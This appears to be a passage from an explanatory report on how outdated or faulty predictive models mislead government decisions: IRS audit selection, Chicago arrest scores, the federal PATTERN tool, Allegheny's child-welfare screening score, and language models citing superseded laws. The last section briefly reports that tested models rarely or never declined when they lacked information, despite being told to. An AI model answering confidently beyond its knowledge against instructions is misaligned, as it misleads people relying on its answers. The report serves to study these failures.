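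IRS officials told GAO that most of the original rules check eligibility conditions, such as whether a child lives with the person claiming, and that these rules had not changed since 2001. They also said the IRS had regularly evaluated the rules' performance. This defence is reasonable for a rule against claiming the same child twice, which does not go out of date unless the law changes, but it is weaker for a risk score, which estimates how often people with certain characteristics make errors. GAO saw notes from annual meetings where staff had reviewed some of the rules and considered new legislation, but it saw no sign of a systematic review of all the components. The written assessment the IRS provided to support the rules dated from 2001.

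GAO did not test whether the old scores had become less accurate, or whether changes in family life since 2001 had affected them. IRS researchers have said that outdated models may be one reason the agency audits Black taxpayers at higher rates than others, and that incomplete data on where children live and how they are related to the person claiming them may be another. The researchers have not shown how much of the difference comes from the age of the models. Measuring that would require comparing the scores with random audits of EITC returns from different years, and the IRS now does fewer than 500 of those audits a year.

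### How silence counts as success

The IRS mainly used the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the return, to evaluate the Dependent Database. If a taxpayer does not answer the IRS's letters, or answers with too little evidence, the IRS refuses the credit and records the audit as one that changed the return. These cases are called default audits. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that the Dependent Database selected ended because the taxpayer never replied.

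Some people who did not answer the audit letter had probably made a false claim and knew it. Others may have moved or had trouble reading the letter, and GAO cites evidence that low-income taxpayers are more likely to face such problems. IRS research also found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. An unanswered letter therefore does not show that the claim was wrong, but the no-change rate counts it as if it did.

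Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 returns in each of two years, and more people fail to reply in the second year. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone who replies sends enough evidence to settle their audit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replied, claim was wrong | 550 | 420 |
| Replied, claim was correct | 200 | 180 |
| Did not reply | 250 | 400 |
| Official no-change rate | 20% | 18% |
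| No-change rate among those who replied | 26.7% | 30% |
| Wrong claims in total, if 60% of those who did not reply were wrong | 700 | 660 |
| People refused a credit they were entitled to | 100 | 160 |

The official rate improves from 20% to 18%. But the audits now catch fewer people who made a wrong claim, and 60 more people lose money they were entitled to. A manager who saw only the official rate would conclude that selection had got better.

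The result depends on the last assumption, which nobody can check from the audit files. If 95% of the people who did not reply had made a wrong claim, the audits would have reached about 788 wrong claims in the first year and 800 in the second, so selection really would have improved slightly. With these numbers, selection improves only if that share is above about 87%. IRS officials said that past research did not suggest that many non-responders were entitled to the EITC. They accepted that some were, and that the estimated error rate could therefore be too high.

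The no-change rate can also influence which returns the IRS audits later. The IRS plans its audits partly from the results of earlier ones, and it built the 2009 model by looking for patterns in past audits that ended in a change. If default audits count as changes, a model can lower the no-change rate by selecting people who do not answer letters. GAO warned that the IRS might be selecting such people disproportionately.

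A new model replaced the 2009 one in 2024. In a pilot, it picked largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of its audits were default audits. Here too, the lower rate could mean that the model is better at finding wrong claims or that it is better at finding people who will not reply.

### What the auditors asked for

In April 2024, GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding default audits, and excluding only audits where the taxpayer never replied. In the invented example, the second and third figures would be the same, and a manager could have seen from either that something was wrong. GAO also recommended regular reviews of all the system's inputs and assumptions, a check on the two outside databases, and more measures of success, such as the amount of money protected. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations.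 It said it had already set up a regular review of its selection algorithms and was using revenue as a second measure. GAO planned to check whether these steps were enough.

A year later, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, published *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), which covers newer models used in other parts of the agency for individuals, medium-sized corporations and large partnerships. By then the DIF formulas had become less dominant and had selected about 29% of the cases that examiners in the division for small businesses and the self-employed closed in fiscal year 2023.

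The IRS does not train its newer models on audit results, so they do not depend on old audit data. The models for individuals and corporations learn how the lines on current returns normally relate to each other, predict what each line should contain, and flag large differences. The IRS retrains them on each year's returns, and the division responsible for the corporate model told TIGTA that this reduces the risk of drift. Retraining does keep the model current on what a normal return looks like. However, unusual returns can be correct, and if many taxpayers start making the same false claim, the model may come to treat it as normal. Audit results would help reveal both problems, and TIGTA recommended that the IRS use them to monitor and refine the models.

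TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for lacking an adequate process to show whether these models did better than the methods they replaced. The IRS had tested the models before using them, in some cases against random samples or past audits, but had not set up continuing checks. Whether a model does better can also depend on the measure. In a pilot, one unfinished model brought in more tax per hour of audit work but had a higher no-change rate, meaning that a larger share of its audits fell on people who had filed correctly. The IRS had not decided whether to use it.

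TIGTA asked the IRS for a plan to measure how well the models already in use performed and to correct any drift. The IRS agreed, "subject to staffing constraints" and to new guidance that it expected from the Treasury. Congress had given the agency $79.4 billion in 2022 to improve its work, but had cut this to $37.6 billion by March 2025. The IRS was also under a hiring freeze and expected to lose staff.

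Nobody has measured how these cuts affected the accuracy of audit selection. TIGTA said only that it was unclear whether the IRS could still carry out its plans for better models and regular evaluation. The partnership model is the clearest example of the risk. A contractor developed it because the IRS did not have enough staff. The IRS then used the new money to hire data scientists who could take over the work, and it became responsible for maintaining the model at the end of 2024. Five months later, TIGTA could not say how the loss of staff would affect the model.

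## Arrest and reoffending scores across generations

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, and prisons use them to estimate whether someone will reoffend after release. Developers often build these scores with data on people who grew up years earlier than the people being scored. The evidence on tax audits did not include a direct test of an old formula on new cases. Researchers have run such a test for arrests by fitting models to one generation of Chicago children and applying them to the next.

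### Two generations of Chicago children

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of child development, which began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children from Chicago neighbourhoods. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s. Illinois criminal records from 1995 to 2020 showed whether police had arrested each person between the ages of 17 and 24.

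The two groups grew up in Chicago under very different conditions. Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who co-wrote the study, writes in an essay for Vital City that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. By age 20, people in the younger group had half the arrest rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s.

Differences in childhood do not explain the gap. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) sorted the same people by how often police arrested them at each age. About 74% of the older group and 88% of the younger group had few or no arrests. The older group's odds of having a moderate arrest record, as opposed to almost none, were about 3 times the younger group's. Adjusting for self-control, sex, race, immigrant background and family poverty raised the ratio to about 4. If only the mix of people had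 changed (an input shift), the adjustment should have removed most of the gap.

Montana and colleagues built several models using data from the older group. The simpler of the two main models was a logistic regression with six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's main caregiver. The fuller one used 35 features, including neighbourhood conditions, and a method called lasso that shrinks the weights to prevent overfitting.

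### What a slope of 0.53 means

The table shows how well each model predicted arrest between 17 and 24.

| Model | Tested on | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | Older group | 0.97 | 0.726 |
| Six risk factors | Younger group | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| 35 features | Older group | 0.99 | 0.730 |
| 35 features | Younger group | 0.64 | 0.712 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting a straight line through zero:

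actual share arrested = slope × predicted probability

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.53, police arrest only about 21 of every 100 younger people with a score of 40% (0.53 × 40%), so the model overpredicts their risk by 89% (1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89). For the fuller model, a score of 40% corresponds to an actual risk of about 26%, an overprediction of 56%. These are averages over all scores, so the error at any one score may be larger or smaller.

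The slopes for the older group are close to 1 partly because the researchers fitted the models to those same people. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop, though. The 35-feature model had more opportunity to overfit than the six-feature model, yet its slope fell less. Other methods, including a random forest, gave similar results.

Ranking held up better than calibration, especially in the fuller model, whose AUC fell by only 0.018. An agency that monitored only AUC would have had little reason for concern, even though the model's predictions were more than 50% too high.

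The overprediction also appeared in every racial group the researchers examined, with slopes for the simpler model between 0.45 and 0.60. It persisted among people with very low self-control. Many real instruments rely on criminal history, so the researchers added arrests at 17 or 18 to the models and predicted arrest between 19 and 24. This reduced the overprediction, but the slopes were still only 0.60 and 0.74.

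### Why lowering every score is not enough

Since the scores are too high, an obvious repair is to lower them all. Subtracting 19 percentage points would correct a score of 40%, but would turn a score of 10% into −9%. A logistic regression avoids this problem because it works with log-odds:

log-odds of arrest = intercept + w₁ × (first risk factor) + w₂ × (second risk factor) + …

Lowering the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. When Montana and colleagues fitted the simpler model to the younger group, the intercept fell from −0.770 to −1.696. On its own, this change multiplies the odds by about 0.40, which lowers a score of 40% to 21% and a score of 10% to 4%. In a pure prevalence shift, it would fully correct the scores.

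In Chicago, however, some of the weights had changed as well:

| Risk factor | Weight in older group | Weight in younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 |

In the older group, children of first-generation immigrants had a lower risk of arrest than otherwise similar children, but in the younger group their risk was higher. Lowering every score doesn't change their order, so the old model would still rank these children as lower risk than similar children when it should rank them as higher. It would also give too little weight to having a single caregiver.

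The individual weights are less reliable than the overall pattern. The change in the weight for family poverty could be due to chance, and different weights shifted when the researchers used other sets of features. But three of the model's ten weights changed by amounts that would each occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is unlikely that only the intercept moved.

The weight of self-control as a risk factor, for example, hardly changed. Low self-control raised a person's odds of arrest by about as much in both generations, but the younger generation started from much lower odds. *Marked by Time*, Sampson's 2026 essay about his book of the same name, reports that people from the 1980s generation with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people from the 1990s generation with low self-control. Sampson concludes that the meaning of self-control, in terms of outcomes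 such as arrest, had changed. The similar weights suggest a narrower conclusion, that the change was mainly in the baseline odds of arrest.

### Who counts as high risk

Montana and colleagues also tested whether an old model picks the wrong people. They ranked the younger group by risk twice, once with a model fitted to the older group and once with a model fitted to the younger group, and compared the top quarter of each ranking. Averaged over eight versions of the test, the two lists shared 53% of their members.

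In a group of 400 people, each model's high-risk list would contain 100 names. The two lists would share 53 names, compared with about 25 if both were random. The other 47 people on the old model's list would not be on the newer model's list.

Part of this disagreement is probably chance, because two models fitted to different small samples from one generation would also disagree somewhat. The researchers report no test of how much. They point out that when they fitted different types of model to the older group, the lists overlapped by 65% to 98%, so the choice of method cannot account for most of the disagreement, but all those models used data on the same people. The overlap between generations was highest, at 64%, for the 35-feature model, whose AUC had hardly fallen. Many of the people who appeared on only one of its lists may therefore have been close to the cutoff.

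### How far the Chicago results reach

The study covers about a thousand people from one city, and no court used its models. Its sample comes from the general population, most of whom are never arrested, while courts score only people who have already been arrested. The researchers expect similar errors among defendants but say this still has to be tested.

The outcome was arrest, which depends on the police as well as on behaviour. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed about half the difference between generations to changes in crime and about half to changes in policing. Leaving out drug arrests, over which police have a lot of discretion, made almost no difference to the results. Either cause would make a model overpredict arrest, but a judge assessing how dangerous someone is needs to distinguish them, because people do not become less dangerous when police make fewer arrests.

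The direction of the error depends on the period. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years, but many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed. A model fitted to the years with the fewest arrests could underpredict arrests in the next generation.

### New York's pretrial score

Courts have used instruments without updating them for longer than the gap between the two Chicago groups. According to Montana and colleagues, New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed its pretrial instrument in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020. They say intervals of ten years, or even more than 15, between updates are common. In Vital City, Sampson uses New York as his example and describes its instruments as unchanged for nearly two decades.

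The long interval does not prove that New York's score had become inaccurate, and neither publication reports figures on its performance. The score predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the 89% from Chicago does not apply to it. A proper test would compare predicted and actual attendance for each year, though attendance data would cover only the defendants whom judges had released.

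The harm from an inflated score depends on how a court uses it. If a judge releases only defendants scored below 30%, a defendant scored at 40% stays in jail even if the true risk is 21%. If the judge instead detains the highest-scoring fifth of defendants, inflating every score by the same proportion doesn't change who is detained. But the court may then be jailing people whose actual risk is low. Montana and colleagues compare the court's decision to one in intensive care, where doctors decide whether to withdraw life support based on a patient's chance of survival rather than how that chance compares with other patients'.

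Sampson argues that inflated scores can also become self-fulfilling. A person who loses a job or is refused an apartment because of a supposed criminal character has fewer ways to avoid crime. Sampson calls this cycle the "character trap". This feedback would make an outdated model look more accurate than it was. The essay gives no estimate of how often this happens.

The same problem affects estimates of whether crime prevention pays. A well-known analysis of the Perry Preschool programme, whose participants were born around 1960, put its benefits at more than seven times its cost, partly because participants committed fewer crimes as adults. These participants grew up as crime was rising. If a programme prevents a fifth of offences, it prevents 60 in a group that would have committed 300, but only 30 in a later group that would have committed 150. The benefit from reduced crime is then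 half as large, even though the programme works equally well.

These findings do not show that judges would do better without scores. Montana and colleagues did not compare judges against the scores, and they note that judges may also rely on an outdated view of crime.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the federal prison system to have a risk score and the government to check it every year. The Bureau of Prisons began using the score, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), in January 2020.

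Men and women are scored separately, and each prisoner gets a general score for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. On the general score, a man receives 35 points if he is under 26 and none if he is over 60. His criminal history can add as many as 40 points, and completing prison programmes can take off as many as 12. The total places him at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn 15.

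Developers fitted the current version to 150,592 people released in the fiscal years 2009 to 2013. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) tested it on later releases, and the institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) added people released in 2019. The institute, which is the Justice Department's research agency, counts any new arrest within three years, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody as reoffending. The table gives the results for men.

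| Score and risk level | 2009–13 (used to build the tool) | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending: minimum | 11% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.3% | – |
| Any reoffending: low | 32% | 30.3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Any reoffending: medium | 55% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 53.8% | – |
| Any reoffending: high | 75% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Violent: minimum | 2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
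| Violent: low | 10% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Violent: medium | 20% | 21.3% | 19.9% | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Violent: high | 35% | 35.0% | 35.6% | 36.5% | 38.7% |

The general score has no comparable figures for 2019 because the attorney general changed the boundaries between its levels in 2022.

PATTERN produces points instead of a probability, so the first column serves as the prediction for each level. By this measure, its calibration barely changed. The largest difference is for men at high risk of violence, whose rate rose from 35% to 38.7%, which would be a slight underprediction. Ranking was also stable, with an AUC for the men's general score of 0.784 for releases in 2014–15 and 0.775 for 2019.

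Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* calls the predictive powers of risk instruments "quick to erode". PATTERN is a counterexample, at least over these years. One likely reason is that the overall reoffending rate changed little, from 47.7% of people in the original data to 44.8% of those released in 2019, whereas arrests in Chicago fell steeply. The test also included few people from the newest generation, because federal prisoners are mostly older. Only 8.2% of those released in 2019 were under 26.

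The Chicago data suggest another reason. Neil and colleagues found that the share of people with frequent arrests over many years (4.9% in the older group and 3.7% in the younger) differed much less between generations than the share with moderate records. Arrest rates within this small group did change, but PATTERN's outcome is a yes or no, so four new arrests count the same as two. Results by year of birth would allow a closer comparison with Chicago, but the 2023 review breaks results down only by sex and race.

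### A growing gap at the same score

Although the averages were stable, the difference between racial groups changed. The National Institute of Justice compared Black and White men with the same general score. It found no statistically significant difference in reoffending among those released in 2014–15. Among 2016 releases, the score overpredicted the risk of Black men by 2% relative to White men, and among 2017 releases by 3%. By 2019 the gap was 6.6 percentage points.

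Among 2019 releases, the general score also overpredicted the risk of Hispanic men by 4.3 percentage points and of Asian men by 9.3 points, relative to White men. It underpredicted the risk of Native American men, who were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than White men with the same score. The violence score underpredicted the risk of Black men by about 5 points. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in the overall figures.

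The institute says that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed to the gap. That would fit Sampson's finding that arrests in Chicago fell most among poor Black youth. But the gap is measured relative to White men, so it could also have grown because White men with a given score reoffended more. Drift doesn't fully explain the disparity for women, because the general score already overpredicted the risk of Black women in the data used to build it. The institute calls these disparities its leading concern about PATTERN. They can affect when people are released, because a man who scores just above the boundary earns less credit towards early release.

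### What the first reviews found

The early reviews also found mistakes unrelated to drift. For example, the developers had counted each day of work in the prison industries programme as a separate completed programme. Correcting such errors changed 37 of the 60 possible weights and moved about 11% of men and 10% of women to a different risk level. Staff at first filled in the forms by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the risk level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same records. The Bureau of Prisons automated the scoring in August 2021.

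Everyone in the table left prison before PATTERN came into use, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The results therefore don't show what happens once a score influences who joins a programme or goes home early. The first evidence of this can come from people released in the 2020 fiscal year, but the National Institute of Justice warns that the pandemic and changes in policing may distort their results. The same events affected the 2019 releases, whose three-year follow-up ended between October 2021 and September 2022.

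### Keeping scores current

Montana and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to add measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation, but nobody knows in advance which measures will matter. Adding neighbourhood data collected at ages 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the overprediction. Another is to give recent cases more weight when fitting a model. If each case lost 20% of its weight every year, a five-year-old case would count about a third as much as a new one. The researchers have not yet tested this method.

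The simplest remedy is to update the models more often. Sampson writes in Vital City that this alone cannot solve the problem, and that models also need to reflect how the meaning of risk factors changes between generations.

Refitting a model every year would not make it fully current, because the outcomes it predicts take years to observe. A model that predicts arrest between ages 17 and 24 can be trained only on people who have already turned 25. When it scores a 17-year-old, even the youngest people in its training data are at least eight years older, a gap within the range that separated the two Chicago groups.

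PATTERN has a shorter delay because its follow-up period is three years, but the results for people released in 2019 did not appear until August 2024. A one-year follow-up would make the data two years more recent but would miss many of the people the score is meant to identify. Of the men released in 2019, 28.5% had reoffended after one year and 46.8% after three.

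## A child-welfare score with faulty inputs

Montana and colleagues found the errors in their Chicago models by comparing predictions with years of arrest records. An official who works with scores every day might notice much sooner when one doesn't fit the person it describes. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provides a rare test of this, because a software fault gave its staff some wrong scores for more than two years.

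### What call screeners see

Staff at the hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and runs the tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20. The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. State rules require an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), investigators never see the score.

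The county used the first version until November 2018. It was a logistic regression with more than 100 inputs per child, including jail bookings and earlier reports to the hotline. It estimated how likely a court was to place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score for any child on the report. The second version predicts only removal from home. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that repeated reports can come from a custody dispute and were less closely linked to serious abuse.

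The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the predictions of a model trained on removals also depend on how readily judges order them. If judges became more reluctant, the model would predict too many removals even if families had not changed.

The first version labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" when a child's score for removal was 18 or more, but a supervisor could still dismiss the report by giving a written reason. Under later rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), if the score is 18 to 20 and a child in the household is under 16, the software preselects an investigation and displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, it preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

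### Zeros in place of records

The tool has to retrieve a family's history while the screener is still handling the report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of these database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool might, for example, score a parent with several jail bookings as having none. Most errors in the final score were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

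The study does not report how the fault was found. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* describes a mistake that would produce such zeros, though it does not link the mistake to them. Programmers had set the tool to look for some data in the tables that hold finished records, but at the time of a call those data were still in temporary tables. Before launch, researchers had checked that the county's system calculated the right scores for past cases. Past cases have finished records, so this test could not have revealed a fault that affected only new cases.

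This was a data fault, not drift, because neither the families nor the link between their histories and the risk of removal had changed. But to a screener the effect is similar, since the score no longer fits the case and no warning appears. The nurses who complained about sepsis alerts in 2020 could tell something was wrong from a sudden increase in their workload, while the screeners had only the details of each case to go on.

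### How often staff followed the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the county's records to calculate the correct score for each report, then compared it with the score the screener had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch and the 17 months after it. They left out reports that had no score, reports that the county had to investigate by law, and reports about families already under investigation.

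The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool at all. Staff still sent about 45% of reports for investigation after the launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score for removal was 18 or more, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

The table shows what staff did when the displayed score was wrong.

| Reports after the launch | Share sent for investigation |
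|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All reports displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports displayed as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

If staff had simply followed the number, the first two rates would have been equal. Staff also investigated about the same share of reports that deserved the "mandatory" label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

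Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had labelled "mandatory" by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as other families with the same displayed score. Staff decisions would therefore have given less evidence of a fault that sent investigators to too many homes than of one that missed children at risk.

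Investigators' findings suggest that staff were right to distrust the low scores. Of the reports they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them.

### Whether the screeners noticed

Screeners could have produced these results without recognising that any score was wrong. Suppose a screener accurately estimates each family's risk from the records, on the same 20-point scale, and averages that estimate with the displayed score. For a family whose correct score is 18 but whose displayed score is 12, the average is 15. For a family that the tool correctly scores at 12, the average is 12. The screener will recommend investigating the first family more often without suspecting a fault.

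The recalculated scores may also make staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the information in a file can change as a case develops, for instance when the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations tended to add damaging information, they would raise the recalculated scores of the families that staff had chosen to investigate. Staff would then seem to have recognized that the displayed scores were too low. The researchers think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did, but they do not separate the two effects.

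In surveys during the tool's first months, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They told a supervisor, contacted technical staff or checked the data themselves. Some of these complaints may have been about missing and duplicate identity numbers, which the county corrected in November 2016. The false zeros lasted much longer. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed it had sometimes displayed wrong scores for more than two years. Screeners could work around individual errors while the cause remained.

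Staff also failed to report a problem they had caused. In late 2017, understaffed and overwhelmed by calls, they began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports they had set aside as probably not serious turned out to have high scores. Their managers had not told the department about the shortcut, and the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* says it was "lucky to catch the issue at all".

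### Why drift would be harder to see

Screeners could see the jail bookings that the tool had counted as zero because the correct records were still available in another system. They would not have this advantage in a relationship shift, when the meaning of a record changes and nothing in the file contradicts the score. In the Chicago data, for example, having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest from one generation to the next. An official could have learned this only from experience with many children, and that experience can also go out of date.

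Allegheny's screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced would correct its errors equally well, but they cannot tell from their data.

The categories for behavioural health diagnoses in the tool's input data changed, so that some became much more or less common than in the data used to build the model. Records of public benefits also stopped matching the older data. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the benefits data and most of the behavioural health inputs from the second version. According to the department, its original checks were insufficient, so analysts had to find such changes by hand. Nothing in its account suggests that screeners' overrides helped.

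### Evidence that people defer to automated advice

Many experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

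Disagreeing with the score takes effort in Allegheny too, since a supervisor who dismisses a high-risk report has to justify the decision in writing. The department's 2024 research summary cites interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

However, many of these experiments tested people who had little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without such evidence, experts did tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. Allegheny's screeners were trained for the job and made real decisions about children, so they were more like these experts than like online volunteers.

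Officials can also disregard a score too readily. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and lacked context. These complaints could point to drift, but caseworkers could also make them about a model that was fully up to date.

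An agency that hopes to learn from staff disagreement with the score has a problem if staff always follow it, because they will not object when it gets worse. It also has a problem if staff never use the score. Their disagreement may rise when the model deteriorates, but the increase will be hard to distinguish from the disagreement that was always there.

### What an override rate can show

From December 2016 to November 2018, Allegheny's staff dismissed 39% of the reports that the tool had labelled "mandatory". The county says that many of these reports concerned older children with long histories in the system, whose latest allegation did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that such children did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The override rate therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what the hotline is for, and should not be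 read as the tool's error rate.

Staff who override the tool can also correct bias or add their own. In a study by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, reported by the Associated Press, the tool would have labelled 32.5% of reports about Black children "mandatory", compared with 20.8% of those about White children, and staff decisions reduced this gap. But another study, cited in the department's research summary, suggests that staff were biased before they had the tool. Among the highest-risk reports, the investigation rate had been 10.6 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children, and this gap fell to 1.8 points after staff began using the tool.

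A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. Suppose staff normally investigate 30% of reports with scores of 11 to 15, and that share rises to 45%. The model may have started to underestimate risk, but the county may also have hired more investigators or appointed a more cautious supervisor. Extra investigators would probably raise the share at every score, and a cautious supervisor would raise it only on their own shifts. If the increase is mostly among families who share a feature, such as a recent move into temporary housing, the model is a more likely cause.

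To make this comparison, an agency has to save the score that staff saw, along with the model version and input values behind it. It can't rely on recalculating the score later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the faulty scores, so they depended on the county having kept them. The agency also needs the screener's recommendation, the supervisor's decision and the reason for any override. The reason should help distinguish a data fault, such as "the father's bookings are missing", from a possible change in the world, such as "several families like this have needed help since the factory closed". "Too much weight on history" does little to distinguish them.

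Asking staff for a reason only when they disagree with the score makes agreeing easier and discourages the disagreement the agency wants to hear about. One way to avoid this is to have screeners record their own rating before they see the score. In a 2018 study that the department summarises, Allegheny's screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 for risk and for severity, and their decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score.

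An agency can then check some of the disagreements against outcomes. When staff investigate a family despite a low score, the investigator's findings show whether they had good reason. When staff dismiss a report despite a high score, nobody visits the family, and the agency may learn of a mistake only if someone reports the child again or the child is seriously harmed.

If the score made the decision alone, the county would lose the first of these checks as well. Suppose the software sent every report with a score of 16 or more to an investigator and closed the rest. A family whose score should have been 19 but was displayed as 12 would get no visit, and the file would show a low-risk report closed according to the rules. The case also would not help to correct the next model, because it would not have been investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues built the second version from only the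 45,801 records, out of 82,211 for children named in reports, in which the county had investigated.

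## Language models in government offices

Call screeners in Allegheny County could check a wrong score against the family's records, but people who ask a government chatbot about a rule usually have nothing to check the answer against, because they are asking to find out what the rule is. Many newer chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they receive. Officials also use these models to draft letters and decisions. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about public services, reports that chatbots of all kinds at three American federal agencies have handled over 70 million interactions.

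When a rule changes, the same question has a different correct answer, which is a relationship shift. A language model may still give the old answer because its training data end before the change, at the training cut-off, or because the agency has given it old documents to search. The supplier can also replace the model behind a chatbot, which can alter its answers even though the agency has changed nothing.

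### Laws that change after training ends

On 1 January 2025, Germany began to let tenants object by email to the termination of their lease, instead of requiring a signed letter. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German laws that, like this one, had changed after November 2024, the cut-off the study set for both models. An AI model wrote the questions and legal experts checked them. The table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion.

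| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Its training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| A collection of statutes with dates | 83% | 83–87% |

The first row overstates the models' ability, because many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer and a guess would often be right. Without documents, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question. Although instructed to decline if they lacked information, ChatGPT-5.1 never did so and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so only 22 times. Prior and colleagues chose questions for which the old law gives the wrong answer, so these figures do not show how often the models are wrong about German law in general.

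Officials handling a backdated claim face the opposite problem, since they need the rule that applied at the time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese court cases from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The models had to name the right version of each relevant article. They scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. The same models could nearly always tell which version an article came from when they saw it on its own, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason for the low scores. A simple hint about the timing of laws raised one model's score on the older cases, that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from about 14% to almost 50%.

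Together, the two studies suggest that models tend to apply the newest law in their training data. This is the wrong version for an old case that falls under an earlier law, and it becomes outdated when parliament changes the law again.

### A benefit threshold that changes on 1 January

Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn up to €1,000 a month, and the limit rises to €1,100 on 1 January. The agency's chatbot uses a model whose training data end the previous summer and contain hundreds of pages with the old figure. The agency updates its web page on time, but last year's leaflet stays among the documents the chatbot searches. If someone asks about the limit in February, the chatbot could still answer €1,000.

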